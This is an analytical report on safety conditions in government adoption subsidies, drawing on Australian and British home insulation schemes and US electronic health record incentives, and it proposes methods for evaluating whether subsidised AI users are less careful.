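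These figures are reassuring for households whose insulation has been in place for a year, but they leave out the first year, when the rate started at about 50 per 100,000 and fell quickly. Insulation lying on a hot downlight usually catches fire early or not at all, so a comparison that starts after a year misses most of the fires caused by bad installation.

Critics and defenders have also used different fire totals. The lowest, 156, counts fire brigade callouts in CSIRO's data. The Australian National Audit Office gave 207 incidents as of August 2010, and its glossary counts any "charring, smouldering or smoking insulation" as a fire incident. Crikey reported that a Senate committee heard a figure of 197 in October 2010. Fire brigades had recorded 163 of these, inspectors had found the rest, and 27 had caused structural damage. Australia's industry department gave a total of 224 in 2012,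 including 30 with structural damage. Most of the gap between 156 and 224 therefore comes from different definitions, since an inspector may count a scorched batt that no fire crew saw. Some of it probably comes from reclassification, because the total fell from 207 to 197 in two months, which means that officials dropped cases or changed how they counted them.

156 is the right figure to compare with earlier years, because the earlier records also come from fire brigades. CSIRO did not compare first-year fire rates, but the analyst Scott Steel did, using CSIRO's data, in an April 2011 article for Crikey. Fire brigades had not separated new insulation from old before the programme, so Steel compared the same stock of older insulation at two dates. That stock included about 70,000 installations less than a year old until January 2009, and none from March 2010, so the drop in its fire rate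 should equal the contribution of those new installations.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Fires a year per 100,000 older installations, March 2007 to January 2009 | 2.83 |
| The same stock from March 2010, when none of it was under a year old | 2.06 |
| Difference, attributed to new installations | 0.76 |
| Applied to 4.33 million homes | 33 fires a year |
| Divided by 70,000 new installations a year | 47 per 100,000 |
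| Home Insulation Program: 154 first-year fires in 1,108,151 installations | 14 per 100,000 |

(The difference is 0.76 rather than 0.77 because Steel worked with unrounded figures.)

Steel concluded that the programme had cut the first-year fire rate by about 70%. The data do not support that conclusion. The 2.83 is based on about 230 fires and the 2.06 on about 75, and counts of that size vary by chance. Allowing for this, the old first-year rate could be anywhere from about 10 to about 85 per 100,000, a range that includes the programme's 14. The 70,000 also counts only retrofits, leaving out insulation that builders put in new houses or owners installed themselves. If there were twice as many of these other jobs as retrofits, and the 33 fires were spread across all the jobs, the old rate would fall to about 16.

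Other biases in the data make Steel's conclusion more likely to be right. After the deaths, fire crews had good reason to note whether a burning house had insulation from the programme, so officials probably missed fewer fires than before. On balance, the programme's installations were probably no more likely to catch fire than earlier ones and may well have been less likely. That is an achievement for a workforce with so many novices, and it contradicts the impression newspapers gave at the time.

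This doesn't show that the programme was safe. On Steel's figures, new installations caused about 33 fires a year before the programme and 154 in the programme's first-year homes, nearly five times as many, because there were about 16 times as many installations. Fire is also only one kind of fault. CSIRO had no figures on how many older installations failed building standards, so nobody knows whether the 24% failure rate was better or worse than before. The trade's earlier record is also a low standard for a government to match, because most states hardly regulated the trade.

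The fire figures also leave out the installers. Austin (2014), in *HIP Royal Commission submission (Part 5)*, compares installers' death rates before and during the programme. Four deaths in 1,108,151 installations is 3.6 per million. Nobody had counted insulation workers' deaths separately before 2009, so Austin assumed one in the previous four years, over 268,000 installations, which gives 3.7 per million. The result depends on that assumption, and even perfect records could hardly have shown whether the work had become more or less deadly. At the programme's death rate, the earlier installations would have led to about one death on average, with a 38% chance of none. Hanger's finding doesn't depend on this comparison, because it concerns whether a better programme would have kept these four men alive.

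### Britain's quality system

Britain's Energy Company Obligation requires medium and large energy suppliers to pay for insulation, heating and similar work, mainly in low-income homes. They recover the cost through customers' bills, so it works like an adoption subsidy that the state orders but does not fund. The current version, ECO4, began in April 2022, and the smaller Great British Insulation Scheme followed in 2023. By March 2025 the two had reached 304,500 homes at a cost of £4.2 billion. About 28,000 of these homes had external wall insulation fitted.

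The energy department and Ofgem, the energy regulator, believe that 98% of the external wall insulation and 29% of the internal wall insulation have major issues that need repair, according to the National Audit Office's *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025). Most of the external faults let in water or trap moisture, which leads to damp and mould. In 6% of the homes, the faults posed an immediate danger, such as exposed live cables or too little ventilation for a gas boiler.

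These shares come from visits to 758 homes between June and August 2025. Another 428 households refused entry, and households with damp walls may have been more willing to let auditors in. But even if every home that refused had perfect insulation, and refusals were equally common for the two kinds of insulation, more than 60% of the external work would still have major faults.

The government had tried hard to prevent this. A 2016 review had found long-standing quality problems in earlier schemes, and a new quality system followed in July 2021, before ECO4 began. Certification bodies approve installers and audit a sample of their work, and a national accreditation service checks the certification bodies. A retrofit coordinator oversees each project. TrustMark, a not-for-profit company, keeps the records and audits some projects against a standard for the whole house. So there were several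 answers to "who checks?", one of the six questions to put to any announced safeguard.

### Why nobody raised the alarm until late 2024

Residents were best placed to notice faulty work, but damp takes time to appear, and few of them could tell good insulation from bad. One told Ofgem that the firm had said there was no reason to complain because the work had been free. The coordinator was supposed to check on the installer, but the installer often hired and paid the coordinator, and some coordinators worked for the same business as the installer. Energy suppliers had no specific duty to ensure quality beyond confirming that the installer was registered with TrustMark. Once a supplier had paid for a job and reported it, the job counted towards its legal target unless Ofgem rejected it.

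Certification bodies had to audit between 3% and 7% of each installer's external wall jobs, depending on its earlier results. That is at least twice the Australian inspection rate, but installers could keep their own rate low. Some appear to have reported fewer jobs to the certification bodies than they had registered with TrustMark. An installer could also move to another body, or join several at once, and get the lighter level of audit because it had little history there. Repairing the few jobs that an auditor picked may have been cheaper than doing every job properly.

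Even so, a 3% audit should have been enough to expose a problem of this size. Installers completed about 23,000 external wall projects before mid-January 2025, and 3% of those is about 700. Certification bodies, which check the individual measure and not the whole house, later audited 4,703 external wall jobs and found major faults in only about half. At that rate, auditors checking 700 jobs would have found about 350 with major faults.

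Nobody put the results together. TrustMark and the certification bodies had no common scale for the severity of a fault until March 2025, so a missing document and a blocked boiler vent might both be recorded as a failure. TrustMark had held the project records in one database since 2020, but its tools for analysing them did not all work until the second half of 2024. It got most of its income from a £45 fee for each installation, so it had to build its systems before the money came in. ECO4 installations grew from 88,505 in the first year to 308,889 in the third, and a review for the energy department found no evidence that the department had ever worked out whether TrustMark's funding matched that growth.

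The department had no seat on TrustMark's board and no direct contact with the certification bodies. Ofgem had monitored quality under earlier versions of the scheme but lost that role in 2021. In November 2022 the department's risk register included the possibility that TrustMark would fail to carry out its checks on time or to the right standard. Officials rated this risk as serious but "very unlikely", so they never passed it up to senior managers. The National Audit Office reported that "nobody we spoke to could give a comprehensive explanation" of the quality system as a whole.

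TrustMark finally told the department about the external wall failures in October 2024, after the BBC had reported on individual mouldy homes. Officials then moved quickly, and by the end of January 2025 certification bodies had suspended 38 installers and Ofgem was writing to 60,000 households. Repairs have been slower. By September 2025 installers had fully repaired 2,934 homes, less than a tenth of the estimated total. The department now offers a free audit to every household with external wall insulation from the two schemes, and the Serious Fraud Office is investigating three companies that worked on ECO4, according to Brearley's (2026) letter to a parliamentary committee, *PAC report on energy efficiency installations*.

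### Which failures came from haste

Most of the precautions missing in Australia were ordinary, and the government introduced nearly all of them before the programme ended. Supervisors had to prove their competence from September 2009, and every installer had to by February 2010, the month of the foil ban. These measures came too late, after a million roofs had been insulated. Delaying the programme by a few months to train installers and study New Zealand's experience would probably have prevented the electrocutions. It would also have postponed jobs during a financial crisis, but the government could have limited that harm by starting with the safer materials and existing firms. New Zealand's Warm Up programme and an insulation rebate in the state of Victoria show that a subsidy can include such precautions. The Australian National Audit Office names an approved product list, compulsory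 training and a sound inspection programme among the features that Australia could have copied from them.

Haste explains much less in Britain, where the government had five years between the 2016 review and the launch of the new quality system. The clearest evidence comes from two other schemes, which paid councils and housing associations to improve homes. They used the same TrustMark system over much the same period, yet comparable audits found major issues in only about 12% of their external wall insulation. The sample was small, with 188 wall insulation jobs of both kinds, and the homes differed, but the gap between 12% and 98% is too wide to be due to chance. A likely reason is that a housing association is left with the building if it becomes damp and has to answer to its tenants, whereas an energy supplier needed only a valid installation to count towards its target. The department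 had also appointed an agent to oversee the schemes it funded directly, but not ECO4.

ECO4 grew too fast in one respect. Its administrators asked installers to fit several measures in one house, whereas earlier schemes had usually involved only one. TrustMark's chief executive, Simon Ayers, told MPs in November 2025 that the organisation should have foreseen the complications, according to the UK Parliament transcript. A trial with a few hundred homes and a random audit would have exposed them at a small fraction of the cost. Instead, about 23,000 homes had external insulation before anyone knew how much of it was faulty.

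How much an inspection after installation helps depends on the kind of harm. Damp develops slowly and a builder can usually repair it, so random checks soon after installation would have caught most of the British problem while it was still small. Electrocution happens during the work, and only training or a ban beforehand prevents it. The same applies to AI subsidies. Officials can sample a hiring tool's decisions and correct a pattern of unfair rejections, but if a tool with access to customer files can leak them on its first day, officials have to check it before paying the subsidy.

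## What subsidies for electronic health records show about safety conditions

Two weeks after Australia announced its insulation programme, the United States began a much larger adoption subsidy. The HITECH Act (Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act) of February 2009 offered money to hospitals and doctors who replaced paper files with electronic health records, the software that holds patients' notes, test results and prescriptions. To claim it, they had to use certified software and put it to "meaningful use". Over the life of the scheme, hospitals received $21.8 billion, and doctors and other office-based practitioners received $16.2 billion, according to *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals*. HITECH is the closest earlier case to an AI subsidy with safety conditions, because it also paid for software that professionals rely on and that can fail without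 anyone noticing.

Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, made its first payments in May 2011, 27 months after the Act, so American officials had time to write their conditions before they paid anyone. Australia, by contrast, had gone from announcement to direct payments in five months.

### What a doctor had to do for $43,720

A doctor who joined Medicare's incentive programme for electronic health records in 2011 could collect up to $43,720 over five years. The maximum fell to $23,520 for those who joined in 2014, and those who joined in 2015 got nothing. From 2015 Medicare also cut its fees for doctors who didn't comply. These figures come from *Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* (2017), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal watchdog. Doctors could instead choose incentives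 from Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, which offered up to $63,750 over six years.

In Stage 1 a doctor had to meet 15 core requirements and five from a list of ten others. These are the core requirements closest to safety:

| Requirement | What the doctor had to show |
|---|---|
| Allergy lists | An entry for more than 80% of patients |
| Electronic ordering | At least one drug ordered through the system for more than 30% of patients on medication |
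| Drug-interaction checks | The function switched on for the whole reporting period |
| Decision support | One automatic rule in use |
| Data protection | A security risk analysis, with any weaknesses corrected |

Most of these requirements concerned whether a function existed or how often staff filled in a field. A doctor with the interaction check switched on met the condition whether or not the check caught a dangerous combination. The security analysis was the exception, since doing it well takes judgement and may cost money. Doctors had to meet the requirements for only 90 days to get the first payment, and for the whole year to get each later one.

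Officials planned to tighten the conditions later. *Electronic Health Records and Quality of Care* (Yanamadala, Morrison and colleagues, 2016) describes a plan in which Stage 2 dealt with exchanging data and Stage 3 with using the records to improve patients' health. But a doctor who started in 2011 received more than two thirds of the $43,720 in the first two years, when only Stage 1 applied. Hospitals were also slow to reach Stage 2, and in 2013 only about 6% met all of its criteria. The government had therefore paid early adopters most of their subsidies before it asked them for better results.

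### How much adoption the money bought

The best evidence on HITECH concerns adoption. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports that Julia Adler-Milstein, a health policy researcher, and a Harvard colleague compared 4,268 hospitals that could claim the money with 851 that could not. Among eligible hospitals, adoption rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, the annual rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The annual rise therefore increased by about 8 points more at eligible hospitals, which the researchers attribute to the subsidy.

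Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2014) reached a less favourable result in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*. Adoption among independent hospitals rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. They estimated that without the subsidy it would have reached 67% in 2011 and 77% by 2013. On that estimate, the subsidy brought adoption forward by about two years. Because the government also paid the many hospitals that would have adopted anyway, each extra adoption cost $48 million.

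The two results differ partly because Dranove and colleagues' analysis ends in 2011, when payments had barely begun, and partly because "adoption" can mean very different things. Anzalone, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records*, found "comprehensive" systems in 2% of the hospitals they had data for in 2008 and in 75% in 2020. Under either result, the subsidy led some hospitals to adopt electronic records sooner than they otherwise would have, so it is reasonable to ask whether the faster adoption harmed their patients.

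### Early harm and later benefit

The most encouraging large study of patients is *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality* (Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein, 2018). Earlier researchers had mostly compared hospitals with and without a system. Lin and colleagues counted each system's functions, because hospitals usually add them one at a time. They followed 3,249 hospitals from 2008 to 2013. They measured how many patients aged 65 and over died within 30 days, across 15 common conditions (UCSF, *Hospital Quality Improves Over Time with EHRs, Study Finds*, 2018).

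Each function that a hospital already had at the start was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher. As those functions matured, the rate fell by 0.09 points per function per year. Each function that a hospital added during the study was associated with a fall of 0.21 points a year. A hospital that began with five functions would start with a death rate about half a point higher than one with none and reach the same rate early in the second year.

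People who install such systems expect this pattern, because staff make mistakes on unfamiliar screens and then learn to use them. But the 0.11 comes from comparing different hospitals at the same date, so it may only mean that hospitals that went digital early had sicker patients. The later gains look too large to come from software alone, since five new functions in use for three years would imply about three fewer deaths per 100 patients. The gains were also concentrated in small and non-teaching hospitals. The researchers suggest that going digital there set off wider efforts to improve care, which could explain some of the gains.

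More direct evidence of early harm predates HITECH. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients* (Bogale, Derseh and colleagues, 2024) reviews 54 studies, including one by Han and colleagues (2005) of a hospital that introduced computerised ordering of drugs and tests. Among children brought in by ambulance or aircraft for specialist care, the odds of death were 3.3 times as high in the five months after the change as in the 13 months before. Five months is too short to show whether the harm would have faded. A 2006 study of another intensive care unit found no rise in deaths after a similar change, so computerised ordering doesn't have to be dangerous, and how a hospital introduces it probably matters a good deal.

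Hospitals that replace one electronic system with another have similar but milder problems. *Electronic Health Record Transitions*, a commentary for doctors, reports that the best study found no rise in deaths after a switch, but that closer analyses found errors such as incorrect doses.

Bogale and colleagues also pooled 42 of their studies and found that electronic records were associated with about 5% lower odds of death. If 40 patients in 1,000 would otherwise die, that is about two fewer deaths. They conclude that the effect may be nil or harmful at first and improve as systems mature. Their estimate deserves some caution as evidence about HITECH because only four of the 54 studies were randomised trials, a third came from outside the United States, and many tested a single feature, such as an alert for one disease. The article also gives two different pooled results for the fuller type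 of record, which different providers can share. One is clearly favourable and the other is indistinguishable from no effect.

One of the randomised trials found harm when software alerted doctors to patients with kidney injury. At the trial's non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% under usual care. These hospitals treated a small share of the trial's patients, so chance may have played a part. Still, even an alert that seems harmless may harm patients.

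### Complications and medication errors

Deaths are a crude measure of safety because most software faults cause nonfatal injuries or no harm. Studies of complications have had more mixed results.

In *The Impact of Meaningful Use and Electronic Health Records*, Trout, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied 349 hospitals in four states in 2013, comparing those with full electronic record systems to 32 with a partial system or none. Hospitals that had certified their meaningful use did better than those 32 on two of eight safety indicators, such as blood clots after surgery. The roughly 30 hospitals that had a full system but had not claimed meaningful use did better on three. Neither group did better on the composite score that combines the indicators. With 32 hospitals for comparison, Trout and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and one year of data can't show whether the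 systems caused any of the differences.

Other researchers have found clear gains. *Economic evaluation and analyses of hospital-based electronic medical records (EMRs)*, a review of international studies, cites a 2019 study by Hydari and colleagues that found a 17.5% drop in patient safety events, which include medication errors and falls.

If the government had chosen the right conditions, hospitals that far exceeded the minimum should have been safer than those that barely met it. In *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds*, Murphy, Wang and Boland (2020) compared seven measures of use with 14 outcomes covering patient satisfaction, spending and infections at 2,362 hospitals in 2016, and found only small, inconsistent associations. For example, patients tended to be more satisfied at hospitals that made more use of electronic ordering for drugs, but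 less satisfied at those that made more use of it for laboratory tests. The study had no data on deaths. Doing more of what the government measured was not reliably associated with better care, though this doesn't show that the software was useless.

The most direct test of safety came from outside the government's scheme. The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that campaigns for safer hospitals, runs a voluntary test in which staff enter fictitious patients into their own hospital's system. A clinician then orders drugs for these patients and records whether the system gives a warning. The orders are drawn largely from cases in which real patients were injured or died. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed the results from 2,314 hospitals.

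| Type of check | Average score, 2009 | Average score, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks (such as allergies and drug interactions) | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks (such as kidney function and age) | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Allergies only | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drugs unsuitable for the patient's illness | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The systems improved by about 16 percentage points on both basic and advanced checks. Basic checks had fewer failures to begin with, so this halved their failures but removed only about a quarter of those in advanced checks. This is roughly what one would expect if Stage 1, which required interaction checks but only one decision-support rule, had pushed hospitals towards simple functions. It is also what one would expect if simple functions are easier to build.

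After nine years and more than $30 billion in subsidies, systems in use still missed about a third of the dangerous orders in the test. The national miss rate is probably higher, because hospitals that volunteer for a safety test tend to care about safety. But the number of hospitals taking the test each year grew from 157 to 1,812, and if the first volunteers were the most committed to safety, the averages understate how much a typical hospital improved.

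### How a vendor passed the certification test

The government relied on certification to guarantee the software. A vendor declared that its product met the criteria, and an approved private body then tested it. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the country's largest vendors of health records software, and some of its staff agreed to pay $155 million to settle claims that it had cheated to get its software certified.

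The software was supposed to draw on a standard database with a code for every drug and dose. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the company instead typed the 16 codes that the test required into its program. It could do this because the testers used public scripts, as lawyers at the firm Goodwin explain in their summary of the government's complaint. The complaint also describes unreliable drug-interaction and allergy checks and gaps in the log of who had done what. Nobody accused the company of hiding these faults with similar tricks, and the complaint doesn't allege that the testers looked for them. The company settled without any finding of liability, so these remain allegations.

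If the allegations are accurate, the certificate failed because the vendor could predict what the test covered and because the test left out things that mattered to patients. Doctors who bought the software could not have known this, and the government says they unknowingly filed tens of thousands of claims for software that did not qualify.

Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, raised the alarm, rather than a certifier or an auditor. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's $155M Settlement with Electronic Health Record Vendor* (2017) dates his lawsuit to May 2015, two years after the certification and two years before the settlement. US law gives a whistleblower a share of what the government recovers, and Delaney received about $30 million. The settlement terms did more to protect patients than the original certificate had, because they also required the company to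 accept five years of outside checks on its software quality, tell customers promptly about safety problems, and let them move their data to a competitor without charge.

Even accurate certification would have covered only part of the problem. Classen and colleagues found that vendor accounted for about 10% of the variation in hospitals' test scores. At least one customer of each leading vendor got a perfect score, while others with the same product did badly, because hospitals configure and maintain their systems differently. The Leapfrog test detects these differences because staff run it on the live system. It also offers some protection against gaming, since it includes harmless orders and disqualifies hospitals whose systems flag too many of them.

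### Payments on a doctor's word

Doctors declared for themselves that they had met the second condition, meaningful use, by entering their figures on a government website, and Medicare paid them on that basis. The HHS Office of Inspector General asked for evidence from a random sample of 100 of the 250,470 doctors and other practitioners whom Medicare had paid between May 2011 and June 2014. Fourteen had not met the requirements or could not prove that they had. From this, the auditors estimated that $729 million of the $6.09 billion paid, about 12%, had gone to people who did not qualify. Because the sample was small, the true share of non-compliant practitioners could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%.

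Some of the failures posed little danger to anyone. Four practitioners, for example, could not show that they had ever printed a list of patients with a particular condition. But six could not produce a security risk analysis, the core requirement that demanded the most thought. If the sample is representative, about 15,000 practitioners nationwide could not have produced one, with a margin of error from about 5,000 to 30,000. Some may have done the analysis without keeping the document, but doctors were required to keep their evidence for six years.

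The agency that runs Medicare agreed to recover $291,222 from the 14. It only partly accepted the recommendation to look for the rest of the $729 million. It promised audits targeted at risky cases, but the auditors said these were not catching errors of this kind. Most doctors therefore faced little risk of having to repay the money. A later audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General estimated wrong payments to acute-care hospitals at $93.6 million, less than 1% of the $10.8 billion paid. That audit mostly found mistakes in the figures that hospitals used to calculate their payments, so it provides little evidence of how carefully they used the software.

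Even so, between 78% and 92% of the sampled population could probably show that they had done what they were paid for. That is a respectable result for a scheme that checked so few documents, and far better than Britain got from a supervised quality system for external wall insulation. The larger weakness was in the conditions themselves, because a doctor could meet them all and still have software that missed a dangerous prescription.

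### Did the conditions make care safer?

HITECH's conditions probably ensured that subsidised systems had basic functions, such as allergy lists and interaction checks, that some buyers would otherwise have gone without. The evidence that the conditions made patients safer is much weaker. There is also no good evidence that the subsidy made hospitals more dangerous overall, and pooled studies of mortality weakly suggest the opposite. HITECH therefore does not prove either that conditions make a fast rollout safe or that speed makes them ineffective.

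Further studies of the same kind are unlikely to settle the matter, because hospitals chose when to adopt, and those that adopted early differed in other ways. For example, Yanamadala and colleagues found that, in 2011 data from six states, 3.7% of medical patients died in hospitals with full systems and 4.4% in hospitals with none. The gap almost disappeared once they adjusted for differences between the patients and between the hospitals.

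They then compared changes from 2008 to 2011 in hospitals that adopted and hospitals that did not, which removes any fixed difference between the two groups. Most results showed no effect. Complications among medical patients fell by about 40% in hospitals that adopted full systems, but surgical patients' risk of death doubled in hospitals that adopted partial ones. (The article's text calls the second result a reduction, but the risk ratio it gives is 2.03.) The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which nobody can check once one group has adopted. The data also end in the year payments started, so they provide almost no evidence about meaningful use.

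Studies cannot easily separate the effect of the conditions from that of the money, because Congress attached the conditions to every payment. The closest comparison group is the 30 or so hospitals in Trout's sample that had full systems but had not claimed meaningful use, and they did at least as well as the claimants. They may have been better run to begin with, or may have put their effort into functions that their own patients needed. Hospitals that were ineligible for the subsidy served well as a comparison for take-up, but comparing death rates is not very informative, because HITECH was for acute-care hospitals and the others mostly treated different kinds of patient.

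Electronic records also change the data that researchers use to judge them. *Economic evaluation and analyses of hospital-based electronic medical records (EMRs)* includes a 2016 finding that hospitals with electronic systems reported their medical patients as more severely ill, relative to surgical patients, because the software made it easier to record every diagnosis. Researchers usually adjust death rates for how ill the patients were. Suppose 40 patients in 1,000 die both before and after a hospital adopts the software, but fuller records raise the number expected to die from 40 to 44. The adjusted death rate then falls by 9% although just as many patients die, a bigger fall than the 5% in Bogale's pooled estimate. The bias can also run the other way, since software that records complications more completely makes a hospital look less safe than it did with paper records.

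## How to measure whether subsidised AI users are less careful

Researchers who studied the health-record subsidies had to rely on hospitals that had chosen when to adopt. A government still planning an AI subsidy can get better evidence by deciding, before the first payment, which firms to compare and what to count.

### The comparison that would settle it

Nobody can observe the same firm both with and without a subsidy, so researchers compare subsidised and unsubsidised AI users before and after the grant. Suppose inspectors check a random sample of AI systems in both groups. The share with serious faults rises from 20% before the grant to 28% a year later in the subsidised group, and from 18% to 21% in the other. Of the 8-point rise in the subsidised group, 3 points probably reflect something that affected everyone, such as a new generation of tools that is harder to test. The remaining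 5 points are the estimated effect of the subsidy. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the subsidy. Yanamadala and colleagues relied on the same kind of assumption when they used the method to study hospitals.

An adoption subsidy also attracts firms that would not otherwise have used AI, so researchers cannot compare their AI use before and after the subsidy. Suppose the state offers a grant to 1,000 firms and not to another 1,000. Without the grant, 300 firms adopt AI and 30 of them (10%) have a serious fault. With it, 600 adopt and 90 (15%) have one. The grant may have made all adopters less careful, or the 300 firms that would have adopted anyway may have kept a 10% fault rate while the 300 newcomers had a rate of 20%. The two cases call for different remedies. If researchers ask all 2,000 firms beforehand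 whether they already plan to adopt AI, they can compare fault rates with and without the grant separately for firms that had planned to adopt and firms that had not.

Researchers also have to choose an outcome to measure. Serious incidents matter most but are rare, so a small study will detect only large changes. Inspection results give more data, but the comparison is fair only if inspectors visit both groups equally often and don't know which firms were subsidised. Documented risk checks, such as a dated test report, are the easiest to collect, but a firm can write the document without doing the check. *AI Safety Governance and Corporate Innovation Speed* (Chen, 2026) uses the annual reports, social responsibility reports and patents of Chinese listed firms to study their voluntary AI safety practices from 2019 to 2024. Its dataset could serve as a measure of documented care, though firms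 write those reports themselves.

### Firms that apply are different from firms that don't

The easiest mistake in comparing subsidised firms with others is selection bias, which arises when the two groups already differed before the subsidy. In 2024 Britain offered small firms in professional and business services half the cost of AI training. *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (DSIT, 2026), which Ipsos carried out for the science ministry, found that the fund had reached many firms already committed to such training. Of the staff who answered its survey, 64% had already had other AI training in the past year. If these firms turned out to be unusually careful, not all of that care could be credited to the fund.

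The bias can also run the other way. According to the Economic Survey of Singapore's *Impact Evaluation of SMEs Go Digital Programme* (2023), firms that received digital grants had lower revenue and productivity beforehand than firms that did not. Poorer firms may have less to spend on testing, which would make the grants look more harmful than they were. Differences in trend are harder to handle than differences in level. *Effect of government R&D grants on SMEs' performance in Korea* (2025) reports that ordinary difference-in-differences gave unreliable results because funded and unfunded firms already had different trends. It corrected for this by weighting the unfunded firms so that their earlier trend matched the funded firms'.

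A lottery avoids the problem. When qualified applicants outnumber places, officials draw names, so the losers are on average as keen as the winners. Britain planned a randomised trial of this kind for its training fund, with 4,000 applicants and 2,000 grants. Only 553 firms applied, 327 won a grant and 181 claimed it, so the government dropped the trial. It spent £381,096 of a £7.4 million budget.

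South Korea's subsidy schemes have had far more applicants than places. *The Impact of Voucher Support on Economic Performance for AI Companies* (Choi and Lee, 2023) reports 1,557 applications for 350 AI vouchers in 2022. Digital Today reported that a related scheme for buying data drew 4,699 firms in 2025, or 10.2 for each place. Officials could have funded the best projects outright, rejected the unsuitable ones and drawn lots for the rest.

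Even if all 350 vouchers had been allocated by lottery, the study could have missed smaller differences between winners and losers. If half of the losing firms did a documented risk check, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rate about 8 or 9 percentage points lower among the winners. If 5% of the losing firms had a serious incident in a year, the winners' rate would have had to be nearly double that for the study to have the same chance of detecting the difference. Inspections and documented checks are therefore more useful than incident counts for a scheme of this size.

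Eligibility cut-offs are a second-best method. If officials score applications and fund those above a cut-off, firms just above and just below it should be nearly alike, so a jump in the fault rate at that point is probably due to the grant. The British fund scored its applications, and it also excluded firms with 250 or more employees, which is another possible cut-off. But the method works only for firms near the cut-off, and it fails if they can adjust their score or headcount to get across it.

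In a staggered rollout, places get a scheme at different times, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. China has introduced its AI pilot zones this way. *Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance* counts Shanghai as a pilot city from 2019, Jinan, Qingdao and Shenzhen from 2020, and Beijing and four other cities from 2021. The order was hardly random, since pilot cities tend to be in richer provinces. *Leveraging artificial intelligence policy for inclusive and sustainable youth entrepreneurship* addresses this by repeating its analysis on only the provinces that have a pilot city. That helps less with Shanghai, Beijing and Tianjin, which are themselves provinces and so have no other cities in the same province to be compared with.

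### What evaluations of AI subsidies have measured

Governments and academics have evaluated several schemes with a proper comparison group. The Economic Survey of Singapore's *Impact Evaluation of Enterprise Singapore's Enterprise Development Grant* (2026) is the most recent evaluation. The grants pay for many kinds of business improvement, including digital tools, so the results aren't specific to AI.

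| Source | Scheme and sample | Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | South Korea's AI vouchers: firms that bought AI with a voucher and firms that did not, followed from 2015 to 2024 | Difference-in-differences | Sales about 30% higher, employment about 6 points higher |
| Choi and Lee | The same vouchers: 217 funded AI suppliers and 125 similar suppliers that officials had rejected, 2019 and 2021 | Matching, then difference-in-differences | Sales 436 million won higher, assets 873 million higher, net profit 232 million lower |
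| Economic Survey of Singapore | Productivity Solutions Grant: about 12,700 recipients and firms without grants, 2017–2020 | Each firm against itself over time, allowing for sector trends | Value added per worker 3.0% higher, revenue 2.2% higher |
| Economic Survey of Singapore | Enterprise Development Grant: recipients and similar firms, 2019–2022 | Each firm against itself over time | Revenue 1.9% and value added 1.6% higher per year |

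All of these outcomes are commercial. The evidence that suppliers' profits fell is statistically weak, but a supplier that is growing while losing money has some reason to spend less on testing, and the study did not check whether any did. The 2023 Singaporean evaluation also left out firms that seemed to have closed during the period, so it would have missed a firm ruined by a data leak.

The defect rates that the Korean voucher agency reported are the closest thing to a safety measure. They fell by 41% to 44% at supported firms, but the agency had no comparison group, and the defects were presumably in the firms' products or services rather than in their AI.

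Routine monitoring is even narrower. Innovate UK (2026) says its BridgeAI programme has supported more than 5,000 organisations. In Singapore, Low's *Oral reply to PQ on outcome indicators for grants* cites a 2020 study of 129 companies in which more than 80% of projects had saved money or time or raised revenue. When a member of parliament later asked about the wider impact of the Enterprise Development Grant, Tan's *Written reply to PQ on broader impact of projects* mentioned estimated cost savings.

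Britain came closest to measuring how careful subsidised AI users are. In its survey of 105 employees whom firms had chosen for training, 84% thought they understood the risks of AI, but only 46% thought they could check the quality of its output. If researchers asked the same questions again after the training, and also asked staff at firms that missed out on the subsidy, they would learn whether the subsidy had made people more careful. The planned next phase of the evaluation focuses instead on productivity, how much training firms provide, and employees' pay and wellbeing. One firm wrote a code of practice for AI after its training, which suggests that paying for skills can make people more careful.

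China's AI zones have attracted far more research. They belong to two national programmes that both provide more than subsidies. One also includes technology demonstrations and policy experiments, for example, so a zone's effect isn't due to money alone. Eleven difference-in-differences studies, including the two on urban innovation and youth entrepreneurship, show what researchers have chosen to measure.

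Five of the others concern cities. *The Carbon Reduction Effect of AI Policy* estimates that zones cut carbon emissions by 6.3% in a sample of 282 cities. Wan and Li, in *How do AI pilot policies affect urban carbon emissions?*, also found a reduction. Peng and Cai (2026), in *Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience*, found a rise of 0.038 in a composite resilience index across 283 cities. Zhu, Zhang and Wang, in *The impact of artificial intelligence policy on urban land green use efficiency*, examined land use in 286 cities. *Can artificial intelligence applications improve food supply capacity?* covers 296 cities.

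The remaining four papers are about firms. *Artificial intelligence, green innovation efficiency, and public health benefits* reports gains in green innovation, and Cui's *How AI Application Empowers Corporate Green Transformation* examines environmental improvements at listed firms. *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk* reports a lower risk of share-price crashes. *Artificial intelligence technology application and corporate ESG performance* (2025) reports better environmental, social and governance ratings. These ratings can reflect how a firm treats its staff and customers, but they combine so many factors that a higher rating need not mean safer AI.

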